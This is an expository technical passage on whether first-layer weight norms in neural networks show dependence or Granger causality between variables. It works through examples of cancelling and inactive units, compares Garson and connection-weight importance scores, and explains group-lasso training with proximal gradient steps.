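# Reading a neural network's input weights as evidence of dependence between variables

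## Input weights and the kinds of dependence they are asked to show

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's output is close to some target. For example, a network might use the present activity of a hundred genes to predict the activity of another gene an hour from now. Some of the weights multiply the inputs directly. If all the weights on an input are zero, that input cannot affect the output. Researchers often also infer the converse, taking a non-zero weight as a sign that the input predicts the target, or even causes it.

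Researchers read input weights this way because they want to map influences from recordings alone. In economics, Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, wanted a testable way to decide which of two related series drives the other, or whether each drives the other. *Gene network inference using continuous time Bayesian networks* applies Granger's idea to gene regulation, and *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* applies it to the activity of neurons. *CITS* (2025) infers circuits from electrical recordings of the visual areas of the mouse brain. Experiments on every pair of genes or neurons would be slow or impossible, so even a fallible map is useful. *Decoding the causal drivers of spatial cellular topology* treats such links as hypotheses that a laboratory can use to decide what to test first.

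### One hidden layer, written out

Take inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units. It computes

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{y} = v^\top z + c.$$

Here $z$ holds the values of the hidden units, $W$ is the first-layer weight matrix, $v$ holds the output weights, and $b$ and $c$ are constants (biases). The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden unit separately. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the two layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

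Each row of $W$ belongs to a hidden unit and each column to an input:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{11} & \cdots & \boxed{w_{1j}} & \cdots & w_{1p} \\ \vdots & & \vdots & & \vdots \\ w_{m1} & \cdots & \boxed{w_{mj}} & \cdots & w_{mp} \end{pmatrix}$$

The boxed entries, running from top to bottom, are the input column of $x_j$, that is, all the first-layer weights that leave $x_j$. Its length is the column norm,

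$$\|W_{:j}\| = \sqrt{w_{1j}^2 + \dots + w_{mj}^2}.$$

For time series, if the network receives the last $K$ values (lags) of every series, the input column of series $j$ contains the weights of all $K$ lags, $mK$ numbers in total. Tank, Covert and colleagues (2017), in *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery*, use the norm over all these weights as the strength of the link from series $j$ to the target. With several target series, they fit a separate network for each, called a component-wise network, because with a shared hidden layer all the targets would share the same input column for series $j$.

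### What "depends on" can mean

An example from physiology separates the meanings. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, describes a simplified system in which respiration drives both heart rate and blood pressure, while neither of those two acts on the other. To put numbers on it, let respiration $R_t$ be Gaussian noise, independent from one moment to the next, and let

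$$H_t = R_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad B_t = R_{t-2} + \eta_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are further independent Gaussian noises and every noise has variance 1. Heart rate $H$ responds to respiration after one step, blood pressure $B$ after two. Does blood pressure depend on heart rate?

Marginal dependence means that the input and the target are statistically related when nothing else is known. $H_{t-1}$ and $B_t$ are marginally dependent because both contain $R_{t-2}$, and their correlation is 0.5.

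Conditional dependence means that an input and the target are still related once the other inputs are known. With respiration among the inputs, the relation disappears because $R_{t-2}$ already contains all the information $H_{t-1}$ carries about $B_t$, and the rest of $H_{t-1}$ is its own noise. Variables can also be dependent conditionally but not marginally. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) take two independent fair coins and a target that equals 1 exactly when the coins differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, but the two together determine it. So neither kind of dependence implies the other, and which one matters depends on the use. A doctor who asks which biomarkers go along with a disease needs marginal dependence, while one who asks whether a particular blood test is still worth doing,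 given all the others, needs conditional dependence.

Granger causality is a comparison of predictions. Predict a series from all the recorded pasts, predict it again with one series left out, and compare the errors. Series $j$ Granger-causes series $i$ if leaving out the past of $j$ makes the best prediction of $i$ worse:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error with } j) < \operatorname{Var}(\text{error without } j).$$

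Suppose the researcher recorded only heart rate and blood pressure. The past of $B$ doesn't help predict $B_t$, so the error variance without heart rate is 2. Including $H_{t-1}$ reduces it to 1.5, so heart rate Granger-causes blood pressure. If the researcher also recorded respiration, the error variance would be 1 with or without heart rate, so heart rate would no longer Granger-cause blood pressure, even though nothing in the body had changed.

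Granger's first definition of causality compares predictions from all the information in the universe with predictions from all of it except one series. He called the use of all that information "completely unreal", replaced it with a specified set of series, and warned that leaving a third series out of the set could produce spurious causality. A statement of Granger causality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set. Granger causality is also slightly narrower than conditional dependence, because an input that changes only the target's spread, not its average, doesn't reduce the squared error. Granger suggested "causality in mean" as the better name.

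A causal edge from one variable to another means that changing the first from outside, with the remaining variables held fixed, would change the second. Altering heart rate $H$ with a pacemaker would not change blood pressure, $B_t = R_{t-2} + \eta_t$, so there is no causal edge from heart rate to blood pressure, whether or not anyone recorded respiration $R$.

Functional dependence, unlike the other four, is a property of the trained network: its output changes for some change of the input, the other inputs held fixed. Given only $H_{t-1}$, the best prediction of $B_t$ is $\tfrac12 H_{t-1}$, and two ReLU units can compute it exactly:

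$$\tfrac12 H_{t-1} = \tfrac12 \max(0, H_{t-1}) - \tfrac12 \max(0, -H_{t-1}).$$

The input column of heart rate is then $(1, -1)$, with norm $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If respiration were also an input, an ideal network would output $R_{t-2}$ and ignore heart rate. A network trained on a finite record will almost never ignore it completely, because chance correlations in the sample make heart rate look slightly useful. Its weights end up small but not zero, so the network depends on heart rate even though the target does not depend on it given respiration.

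The literature sometimes treats these notions as the same. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) defines series $j$ as Granger non-causal for series $i$ if the function $g_i$ that generates series $i$ gives the same value whatever the past of series $j$. This is functional independence, stated for the data-generating function instead of for a trained network. The definition usually agrees with Granger's comparison of errors, but the two differ when one series is an exact copy of another. The same values of $g_i$ can then come from a formula that uses the copy or from one that doesn't, while the prediction error is the same with or without the copy.

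### From a non-zero column to a cause

Someone who concludes from a norm of 1.41 that heart rate acts on blood pressure has made three inferences, each of which can be wrong for a different reason.

A non-zero column of input weights doesn't guarantee that the network's output changes with that input, because later weights may remove or cancel what the column passes on. This can't happen in a linear model, which is probably why reading weights feels so natural. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary researcher predicting Portuguese students' mathematics grades on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model on the grade in Portuguese has a coefficient of 0.77, so one point more in Portuguese goes with 0.77 points more in mathematics. A three-layer network on all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error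 on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large weight in its first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

Inferring from the function to the data's distribution means concluding that the target is statistically related to an input because the prediction changes with that input. This inference fails when the network fits the data badly or fits their noise, and also when inputs are correlated with one another. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that even the best possible linear model can put a large weight on a suppressor, an input that is unrelated to the target but cancels noise in another input. People often make this inference without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how applied researchers move from statements about the predicted outcome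 to the same statements about the outcome itself without justifying the step. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring the importance of inputs, by making the user choose whether the measurement is about one fitted model, the training procedure that produced it, or the process that generated the data. A single set of trained weights belongs to one fitted model, and training again on a fresh sample may give a different set.

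The inference from the distribution to causes says that an input which predicts the target also acts on it. A hidden common cause is enough to break it, and more data is no remedy. As *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) points out, many different generating processes can produce exactly the same conditional distribution. The physiological example has such a twin. Drop respiration altogether, let heart rate be pure noise of variance 2, and let it drive blood pressure directly:

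$$B_t = \tfrac12 H_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\xi_t) = 1.5.$$

Recordings of heart rate and blood pressure from this system have the same distribution as recordings from the original one, so the same network with the same weights is best for both. But a pacemaker would change blood pressure in only one of the two systems.

### What a penalty on weights does

Ordinary training minimises prediction error and nothing else. Since almost any input helps a little on the training sample, almost every weight ends up non-zero, and "non-zero" then separates nothing from anything. Researchers therefore add a charge for weights to the training objective:

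$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{size of the weights}.$$

The regularisation strength $\lambda$ sets the price. A weight now has to reduce the error by more than it costs.

Suppose we predict $B_t$ by $aH_{t-1}$ and add a penalty $\lambda|a|$ to the expected error, which is $2 - 2a + 2a^2$. The sum is smallest at $a = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\lambda}{4}$ when $\lambda < 2$, and at $a = 0$ when $\lambda \ge 2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the coefficient is 0.25, half of what the best prediction requires. At $\lambda = 2$ it is exactly zero, although heart rate predicts blood pressure just as well as before. So a penalty can remove useless weights, but it also shrinks the useful ones, and whether a given link remains in the model depends partly on $\lambda$. For networks the usual choice is a group lasso, which penalises each input's column of weights as a unit and so removes all of an input's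 weights at once.

The classical procedure tests each possible directed link separately, and 100 series have 9,900 of them. A penalised model is attractive because it estimates all the links at once, as Elvira notes for the linear case. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, accept that the weights of one network trained on all the series together are hard to read. They instead return to Granger's comparison and look at the network's errors with a series present and with the same series blanked out.

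### Scoring recovered links against a known truth

To find out whether a method works, researchers run it where they already know the links, usually on simulated data. Two scores are common.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two true links have column norms of 0.9 and 0.4 and two absent links have norms of 0.5 and 0.1, the true link ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Tank and colleagues rank links by gradually raising $\lambda$ and recording which columns are exactly zero at each value. They tested the method on the Lorenz-96 equations, a simple model of climate dynamics, in two settings. In the less chaotic setting, component-wise networks reached an average AUROC of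 0.957 from 500 time points and 0.991 from 1,000. In the more chaotic setting, they reached 0.865 and 0.920.

Turning a ranking of links into a graph requires a cut-off, the norm below which a link counts as absent. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) scores the resulting graph by counting the links one must add, remove or reverse to turn it into the true one, so lower is better. In the example with four links, a cut-off of 0.3 keeps both true links and one false one, for an SHD of 1. A cut-off of 0.45 loses a true link and keeps the false one, for an SHD of 2, while the AUROC remains at 0.75. SHD also tends to favor graphs with few links when true links are rare. If 20 of 90 possible links exist, an empty graph has an SHD of 20, while a graph with all 20 true links and 25 false ones has a worse SHD of 25.

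Both scores depend on which graph is taken as the truth. In the Lorenz-96 test, the networks received every variable in the equations, so no hidden common cause could create a false link. The AUROC of 0.991 on that test therefore measures how well the method recovers links when no variable is missing, unlike in a recording of heart rate and blood pressure that leaves out respiration.

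## What zero and non-zero weights prove about the network itself

We need to know whether the network's output depends on an input before asking what that input's column of weights shows about the data. The network is a formula, so we can use algebra to find out.

### A zero column

The hidden units receive the inputs only through the sum

$$Wx = W_{:1}x_1 + \dots + W_{:j}x_j + \dots + W_{:p}x_p.$$

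If the column $W_{:j}$ is zero, the term with $x_j$ vanishes, so changing $x_j$ does not change the hidden units or anything the network computes from them. This holds for any activation function and any number of later layers. A zero column therefore proves that the network does not functionally depend on $x_j$.

The proof requires that $x_j$ enter the network only through its column. If the network has skip connections, which are extra weights that run directly from an input to the output, those from $x_j$ must also be zero. If preprocessing subtracts the average of all inputs from each input, $x_j$ reaches the hidden units through that average even when its own column is zero. For time series, a column with zeros at some lags proves only that the network does not use $x_j$ at those lags.

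### Non-zero weights that cancel

The converse fails. Take a network with three hidden units, writing $\operatorname{relu}$ for the ReLU activation:

$$\hat y = \operatorname{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \operatorname{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(x_1).$$

The column of $x_2$ is $(1, 1, 0)$, with norm $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Heart rate had the same norm in the network that predicted blood pressure, but that network's output depended on heart rate, while this one's does not depend on $x_2$. If $x_1$ is fixed at 0.5 and $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3, the first two units both go from 0.5 to 3.5, their output weights of $1$ and $-1$ cancel the change, and the output stays at 0.5.

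Two identical units are easy to spot, but cancellation can also involve units that all differ. Since $\operatorname{relu}(u) - \operatorname{relu}(-u) = u$,

$$\operatorname{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \operatorname{relu}(-x_1 - x_2) - \operatorname{relu}(x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(-x_2) = (x_1 + x_2) - x_2 = x_1.$$

The network ignores $x_2$, yet $x_2$ now has the longer column. Its column is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, with norm 2, while the column of $x_1$ is $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, with norm 1.41.

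With a single hidden layer of ReLU units, exact cancellation for all inputs requires a coincidence. Each unit's output has a crease where its argument crosses zero, for example along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. A crease can disappear from the network's output only if another unit has its crease in exactly the same place, as in both examples. If no two units share a crease and no output weight is zero, every crease remains, and a crease whose position involves $x_2$ makes the output depend on $x_2$ somewhere. Training from random starting weights will almost never produce two creases that coincide exactly.

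Near-cancellation does not require such an exact coincidence. If the second output weight in the first example changes from $-1$ to $-0.9$, the network computes $0.1\operatorname{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(x_1)$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 now raises the output by at most 0.1, but the column norm is still 1.41. A penalty on the weights discourages such arrangements, because cancelling weights increase the penalty without reducing the error.

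In deeper networks even exact independence can be robust. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer computes

$$\operatorname{relu}(-\operatorname{relu}(x_2) - 1).$$

The unit's argument is never above $-1$, so it outputs zero for every value of $x_2$, and would still do so if all the weights changed slightly. If $x_2$ has no other path to the output, the network's output does not depend on $x_2$ at all, even though the column of input weights for $x_2$ is non-zero.

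### Units that are never active on the data

In the network $\hat y = \operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_2 - 10)$, the column of input weights for $x_2$ has norm 1. But if $x_2$ always lies between 0 and 1, the second unit's argument lies between $-10$ and $-9$, so the unit outputs zero for every observation and the predictions depend only on $x_1$.

This network functionally depends on $x_2$, since its output changes once $x_2$ passes 10. But $x_2$ never gets near 10 in the data, and within that range the output doesn't depend on it. A claim of functional dependence should therefore state the range of inputs over which it holds. The range of the data can also change unintentionally. If a colleague later enters $x_2$ as a percentage, from 0 to 100, values above 10 will activate the unit and the predictions will go wrong.

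The weights of an inactive unit aren't evidence about the data either. Gradient training adjusts each weight according to how small changes to it affect the error. When a unit outputs zero on every training example, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the error, so without a penalty the weights keep the values they had when the unit was last active, which may be their random starting values.

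The sigmoid activation, $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and never switches off completely. But a sigmoid unit with argument $x_2 - 10$ rises only from 0.000045 to 0.000123 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, which makes no practical difference unless the unit's output weight is very large.

### Proposition 1 of Zheng and colleagues

Forcing a column to zero is a safe way to make a network ignore an input, but it might seem a costly one. Perhaps some functions that ignore $x_j$ are only possible with cancelling weights, and the restriction would rule them out. Zheng, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs*, had to settle this because they fit one network per variable and control which variables may influence which through the first-layer columns. Their Proposition 1 concerns two classes of functions, for networks of a fixed architecture:

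- $\mathcal F$ contains every function that such a network can compute and that is independent of $x_j$.
- $\mathcal F_0$ contains every function that such a network can compute with column $j$ equal to zero.

The proposition states that $\mathcal F = \mathcal F_0$, so the restriction costs nothing.

One half of the proof is the argument about zero columns given above. For the other half, take any network $f$ whose output is independent of $x_j$. Since the value of $x_j$ makes no difference, set it to zero and call the resulting input $\tilde x$, so that $f(x) = f(\tilde x)$. Let $\tilde W$ be $W$ with column $j$ replaced by zeros. Then

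$$W\tilde x = \sum_{i \ne j} W_{:i}x_i = \tilde W x.$$

Setting input $j$ to zero has the same effect on the hidden units as setting column $j$ of $W$ to zero. So if we replace $W$ with $\tilde W$, whose column $j$ is zero, and leave all later weights unchanged, the network still computes $f$.

In the first cancelling example, deleting the column of $x_2$ leaves $\operatorname{relu}(x_1) - \operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_1)$, which is still $\operatorname{relu}(x_1)$. We can also adapt the proof to a network whose output does not change with $x_j$ over the range of the data but may change outside it. If zero lies outside that range, we can fix $x_j$ at a value $c$ inside it, delete the column and add $cW_{:j}$ to the biases.

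The proposition guarantees that some network with a zero column computes the function. Training may have produced a different network that computes the same function with a non-zero column, so we cannot infer dependence from a particular non-zero column. Zheng and colleagues measure dependence by the size of the derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$, averaged over inputs. This measure is zero exactly when the function is independent of $x_j$. They are careful to claim only that the measure is zero *if* the column norm is zero.

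Their algorithm then uses the column norm in place of the derivative. This is harmless for ensuring that the graph has no cycles. Every true functional dependence appears among the non-zero columns, so if the graph of non-zero columns has no cycle, the smaller graph of true dependences has none either, since removing edges can't create one. But the substitution matters for reading off individual edges, because a non-zero column doesn't prove that the network's output depends on that input.

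*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods for learning causal graphs. According to its appendix, Zheng and colleagues proved that a network is independent of an input "if and only if" the input's first-layer column is entirely zero. As a statement about the weights of a given network, this is refuted by the three-unit example. The error doesn't affect the benchmark's scores, which compare the recovered graphs with known ones. But a reader who relied on the sentence would wrongly conclude that the network in that example depends on $x_2$.

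### Why column norms don't measure strength

Suppose the network does depend on two inputs, and someone wants to know which matters more. In

$$\hat y = \operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_2)$$

the inputs play identical roles and both columns have norm 1. For any positive $a$, $\operatorname{relu}(au) = a\operatorname{relu}(u)$, so multiplying the second unit's incoming weight by 0.01 and its outgoing weight by 100 changes nothing in the output:

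$$\operatorname{relu}(x_1) + 100\operatorname{relu}(0.01\,x_2) = \operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_2).$$

The column norms are now 1 and 0.01. Rescaling the first unit instead would make them 0.01 and 1. Both versions make the same prediction for every input, but the cut-off of 0.5 that Zheng and colleagues use in one experiment would delete $x_2$ from the first version and $x_1$ from the second.

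Every ReLU unit has a free scale factor of this kind, so a layer of 50 units has 50 of them. Prediction error is the same for all values of these factors, so their values depend on the starting weights, the training algorithm and the penalty.

The networks of Zheng and colleagues use sigmoid units, for which the symmetry isn't exact. A tiny column can still carry a full-sized effect, because a sigmoid is almost straight near zero. For $x_2$ between $-1$ and $1$,

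$$\frac{400}{1 + e^{-0.01x_2}} - 200 \approx x_2,$$

with an error below 0.00001. The input weight is 0.01, and the output rises one for one with $x_2$.

Changing the unit of measurement has a similar effect on the norms. Suppose heart rate, in beats per minute, has a column norm of 1.41. In beats per second, every value is 60 times smaller, so the weights must be 60 times larger to give the same predictions, and the norm becomes about 85. The usual remedy is to standardise each input by dividing it by its standard deviation in the sample. The weights then refer to comparable changes, but they depend on who was in the sample. For the same formula, heart rate has smaller weights in a study of resting patients, whose heart rates vary little, than in a study that includes exercise.

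Standardising can also remove information that a method was using. Yi and colleagues standardised simulated data on ten variables and measured the structural Hamming distance between the estimated and true graphs. Standardising raised the distance from 12.4 to 16.1 for the network method of Zheng and colleagues on non-linear data, and from 1.5 to 18.0 for the earlier linear method on linear data. In simulations like these, variance tends to grow from causes to effects, so the raw scales contain information about the true graph.

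### Scores that multiply weights along paths

Later weights can amplify or cancel what a column passes on, so one obvious fix is to include them. With one hidden layer, each path from $x_j$ to the output runs through one hidden unit $k$ and has the weight product $v_k w_{kj}$. Several scores combine these products in different ways.

The sum of their absolute values gives a valid bound. A ReLU unit has slope 0 or 1, so when $x_j$ changes by some amount, the output changes by at most

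$$\sum_k |v_k|\,|w_{kj}|$$

times that amount. In the rescaled example the sum for $x_2$ is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, as it was before the rescaling. A small sum therefore proves that the effect per unit of the input is small. A large sum proves nothing, since in the three-unit example it is 2 for an input with no effect. As Yi and colleagues describe, GraN-DAG, another method for learning causal graphs, uses such products of absolute weights, extended to all layers, as its edge strengths.

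Garson proposed an older score in 1991. It divides each hidden unit's importance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute weights. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of biomass processing, writes the formula out. In the present notation it is

$$S_j = \sum_k |v_k|\,\frac{|w_{kj}|}{\sum_i |w_{ki}|}, \qquad G_j = \frac{S_j}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

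The shares $G_j$ add up to 100%. Olden and Jackson used a simpler sum in 2002, the connection-weight score, which keeps the signs:

$$O_j = \sum_k v_k w_{kj}.$$

If the activation function is linear, $O_j$ equals the slope of the output with respect to $x_j$. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* links $O_j$ to the coefficients of a linear model in this way. With other activation functions, $O_j$ can differ from the slope, as it does in some of the small networks below. In the second row, $x_2$ lies between 0 and 1.

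| Network | Does the output depend on $x_2$? | Column norm of $x_2$ | Garson's share of $x_2$ | Connection-weight score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\operatorname{relu}(x_1{+}x_2) - \operatorname{relu}(x_1{+}x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(x_1)$ | no | 1.41 | 33% | 0 |
| $\operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_2 - 10)$ | not on the data | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| $\operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_2)$ | yes | 1 | 50% | 1 |
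| $\operatorname{relu}(x_1) + 100\operatorname{relu}(0.01x_2)$ | yes | 0.01 | 99% | 1 |
| $\operatorname{relu}(x_1) + \operatorname{relu}(x_2) + \operatorname{relu}(-x_2)$ | yes | 1.41 | 67% | 0 |

The connection-weight score handles the cancelling units and the rescaling correctly, but it fails on the last network, which computes $\operatorname{relu}(x_1) + |x_2|$. The two path products for $x_2$ have opposite signs and cancel, so its score is zero even though the output rises when $x_2$ moves away from zero in either direction. Garson's share avoids this error, but it gives a third of the importance to an ignored input in the first network, and in the fourth the rescaling alone moves it from 50% to 99%. Some descriptions of Garson's method leave out the division inside each hidden unit, and that version is unaffected by the rescaling. Both scores treat the inactive unit in the second network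 as if it were active.

Comparisons of Garson's method and the connection-weight score on simulated data have given opposite results. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) simulated data with known relationships because an earlier comparison had used real ecological data, where the true importance of each variable is unknown. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the connection-weight score and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most, did worst. Fischer argued in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015) that most such comparisons share the same flaws, and in a new simulation found Garson's method preferable to the connection-weight score in every sample.

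The last row of the table suggests how both results could be right. A signed sum should do well when each input always pushes the output in the same direction, and badly when effects change direction. If so, which method does better depends on the relationships the researchers chose to simulate. Someone with real data doesn't know the relationships in it, so they can't tell which comparison applies. Even a good ranking doesn't show whether the inputs at the bottom have any effect.

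Both scores use the weights alone. As Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, point out, derivatives of the output also take into account the activation functions and the values of the inputs. How much this can matter is visible in a textbook-sized case. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, a manual page from a package for the programming language R, lists nine weights for a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Reading the constants first, as is usual in R, and taking the hidden units to be sigmoids, the units are

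$$z_1 = \operatorname{sigmoid}(13.12 + 1.49x_1 + 0.16x_2), \qquad z_2 = \operatorname{sigmoid}(-0.11 - 0.19x_1 - 0.16x_2),$$

and the output is $0.56 - 0.52z_1 + 0.81z_2$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the constant 13.12 keeps $z_1$ above 0.99999, so that unit is effectively a constant. All the visible variation comes from $z_2$, in which $x_1$ has about 1.2 times the effect of $x_2$. The column norms put the ratio at 6.6, the connection-weight scores at 4.4 and Garson's shares at 2.2. All three are too high because they include the large weight of 1.49 into a unit that no longer responds.

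The signs of weights can also be over-read. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial* describes a rule that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. The unit $\operatorname{relu}(x_1 - x_2 + 10)$ satisfies the rule, but for inputs between 0 and 1 it equals $x_1 - x_2 + 10$, so the effect of $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$.

Garson's method needs no further training, and applied studies such as *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* still use it. But the shares it assigns to inputs always add up to 100%, so they can't show that every input is irrelevant, and even a network trained on pure noise would produce a ranking. Olden and Jackson's 2002 paper addressed this with a randomisation test, which retrains the network many times on shuffled targets to find out how large a score chance alone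 produces.

### Weights between features in language models

Researchers who study language models face the same problem with features, recurring patterns such as "text in Hebrew" that they extract from a model's internal activity. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, multiplying out its weights gives non-zero links even between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these links interference weights. They trained a model twice to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights matched across the two runs, but the interference weights did not. In a harder variant, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

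*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that, in a trained model, the largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 non-zero in their sparsest models. The parts of the model needed for simple tasks, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar prediction error. One circuit, which closes a string of code with the matching quotation mark, uses nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than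 in ordinary models. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which such small, readable circuits could misrepresent what the model computes.

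## Training a network so that irrelevant inputs get exactly zero weight

A network ignores any input whose weight column is zero, but it may also ignore an input whose column is non-zero. Training the network so that every input it can do without gets a zero column makes the remaining columns more informative. Tank and colleagues built their 2018 method for time series on this idea. They want to "interpret the outgoing weights of the inputs as a measure of dependence", but acknowledge that zero weights are "a sufficient but not necessary condition" for the absence of a Granger-causal link, since non-zero weights can cancel. They therefore use a penalty that is larger for cancelling weights than for zeros.

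### One network for each target

An ordinary forecasting network takes the past of, for example, 20 series and predicts all 20 next values through the same hidden layer. Suppose series 3 influences series 1 but not series 2. The input weights for series 3 can't all be zero, because the prediction of series 1 depends on that series. For the prediction of series 2 not to depend on series 3, every path from series 3 to the second output must contain a zero weight, or the paths must cancel. This condition involves combinations of weights in different layers, so a penalty on one block of weights can't enforce it. A shared network also makes every target use the same lags.

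Tank and colleagues avoid this with component-wise networks, one for each of the 20 series. Series 3 can then have a zero column in the network for series 2 and a non-zero one in the network for series 1. Each network has 20 columns, so there are 400 possible links, including one from each series to itself. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026) point out in *Mask2Cause* that separate networks share few parameters and require a lot of computation as the number of series grows.

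### The group lasso objective

The network for series $i$ minimises

$$\sum_t \bigl(x_{ti} - g_i(x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-K})\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} \|W_{:j}\|,$$

where $g_i$ is the network's prediction and $W_{:j}$ is the input column of series $j$, with the weights of all $K$ lags.

The penalty uses the unsquared norm $\|W_{:j}\|$ because it can set all of an input's weights to zero together. The gradient of this norm has length 1 however short the column is, so the pull towards zero stays at $\lambda$ until the whole column is zero. A ridge penalty, which adds up squared weights, pulls on each weight in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks and never takes it all the way to zero. The ordinary lasso, which adds up absolute values, does set single weights to zero, but an input disappears only if all its weights happen to reach zero, and with ten hidden units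 and five lags there are 50 of them.

Let $G_j$ be the gradient of the prediction error with respect to column $j$, computed where that column is zero. Moving the column a small distance $d$ away from zero lowers the error by at most about $\|G_j\|d$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda d$. If $\|G_j\| < \lambda$, the penalty rises by more than the error falls, so the column stays at zero and input $j$ has no effect on the network's output.

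### Why plain gradient descent misses zero, and the proximal step

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from each weight the gradient times a small number $\gamma$, the learning rate. Suppose a weight $w$ of 0.003 has no effect on the prediction error, with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$. The gradient of the penalty $\lambda|w|$ is 1, so the next value is $0.003 - 0.01 = -0.007$. The gradient is then $-1$, and the weight returns to 0.003. It alternates between these two values for as long as training continues. A smaller learning rate makes the jumps smaller, but it generally doesn't make the weight exactly zero.

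Proximal gradient descent handles the penalty separately. Each iteration first takes an ordinary gradient step on the prediction error alone. It then shortens every input column by $\gamma\lambda$, and sets a column to zero if it is no longer than that:

$$W_{:j} \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\|W_{:j}\|}\right) W_{:j}.$$

For example, the column $(0.3, 0.4)$ has norm 0.5. With a threshold $\gamma\lambda$ of 0.2, the factor is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$ and the column becomes $(0.18, 0.24)$, with norm 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, $1 - 0.6/0.5$ is negative, so the whole column becomes zero. Weights in later layers get only the gradient step.

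The formula gives the new column $u$ that minimises $\tfrac12\|u - W_{:j}\|^2 + \gamma\lambda\|u\|$. The first term keeps $u$ close to the old column $W_{:j}$, and the second penalises the length of $u$. The best $u$ points in the same direction as the old column, so only its length $r$ remains to be found. When the old column has length 0.5 and $\gamma\lambda = 0.2$, the expression to minimise is $\tfrac12(r - 0.5)^2 + 0.2r$, which is smallest at $r = 0.3$.

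A column at zero can become nonzero again. The next gradient step moves it by $\gamma\|G_j\|$, and it stays nonzero after the shortening if $\|G_j\| > \lambda$, the same condition as before.

A later version of the paper, *Neural Granger Causality* (Tank, Covert and colleagues, 2018), compares optimisers on the Lorenz-96 climate equations. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, ranked links about as well as the proximal method. Its AUROC was 0.983 against 0.980 in the less chaotic setting and 0.951 against 0.941 in the more chaotic one. But Adam leaves small non-zero values where the proximal method gives exact zeros, so anyone using Adam has to choose a cut-off before calling a link absent.

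### Selecting lags, and the recurrent version

The group lasso keeps or removes a series with all its lags together. Tank and colleagues also use a hierarchical penalty that can trim the longer lags and keep the shorter ones. Writing $W_{:j}^{k}$ for the weights of series $j$ at lag $k$, it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl\|(W_{:j}^{k}, \dots, W_{:j}^{K})\bigr\|.$$

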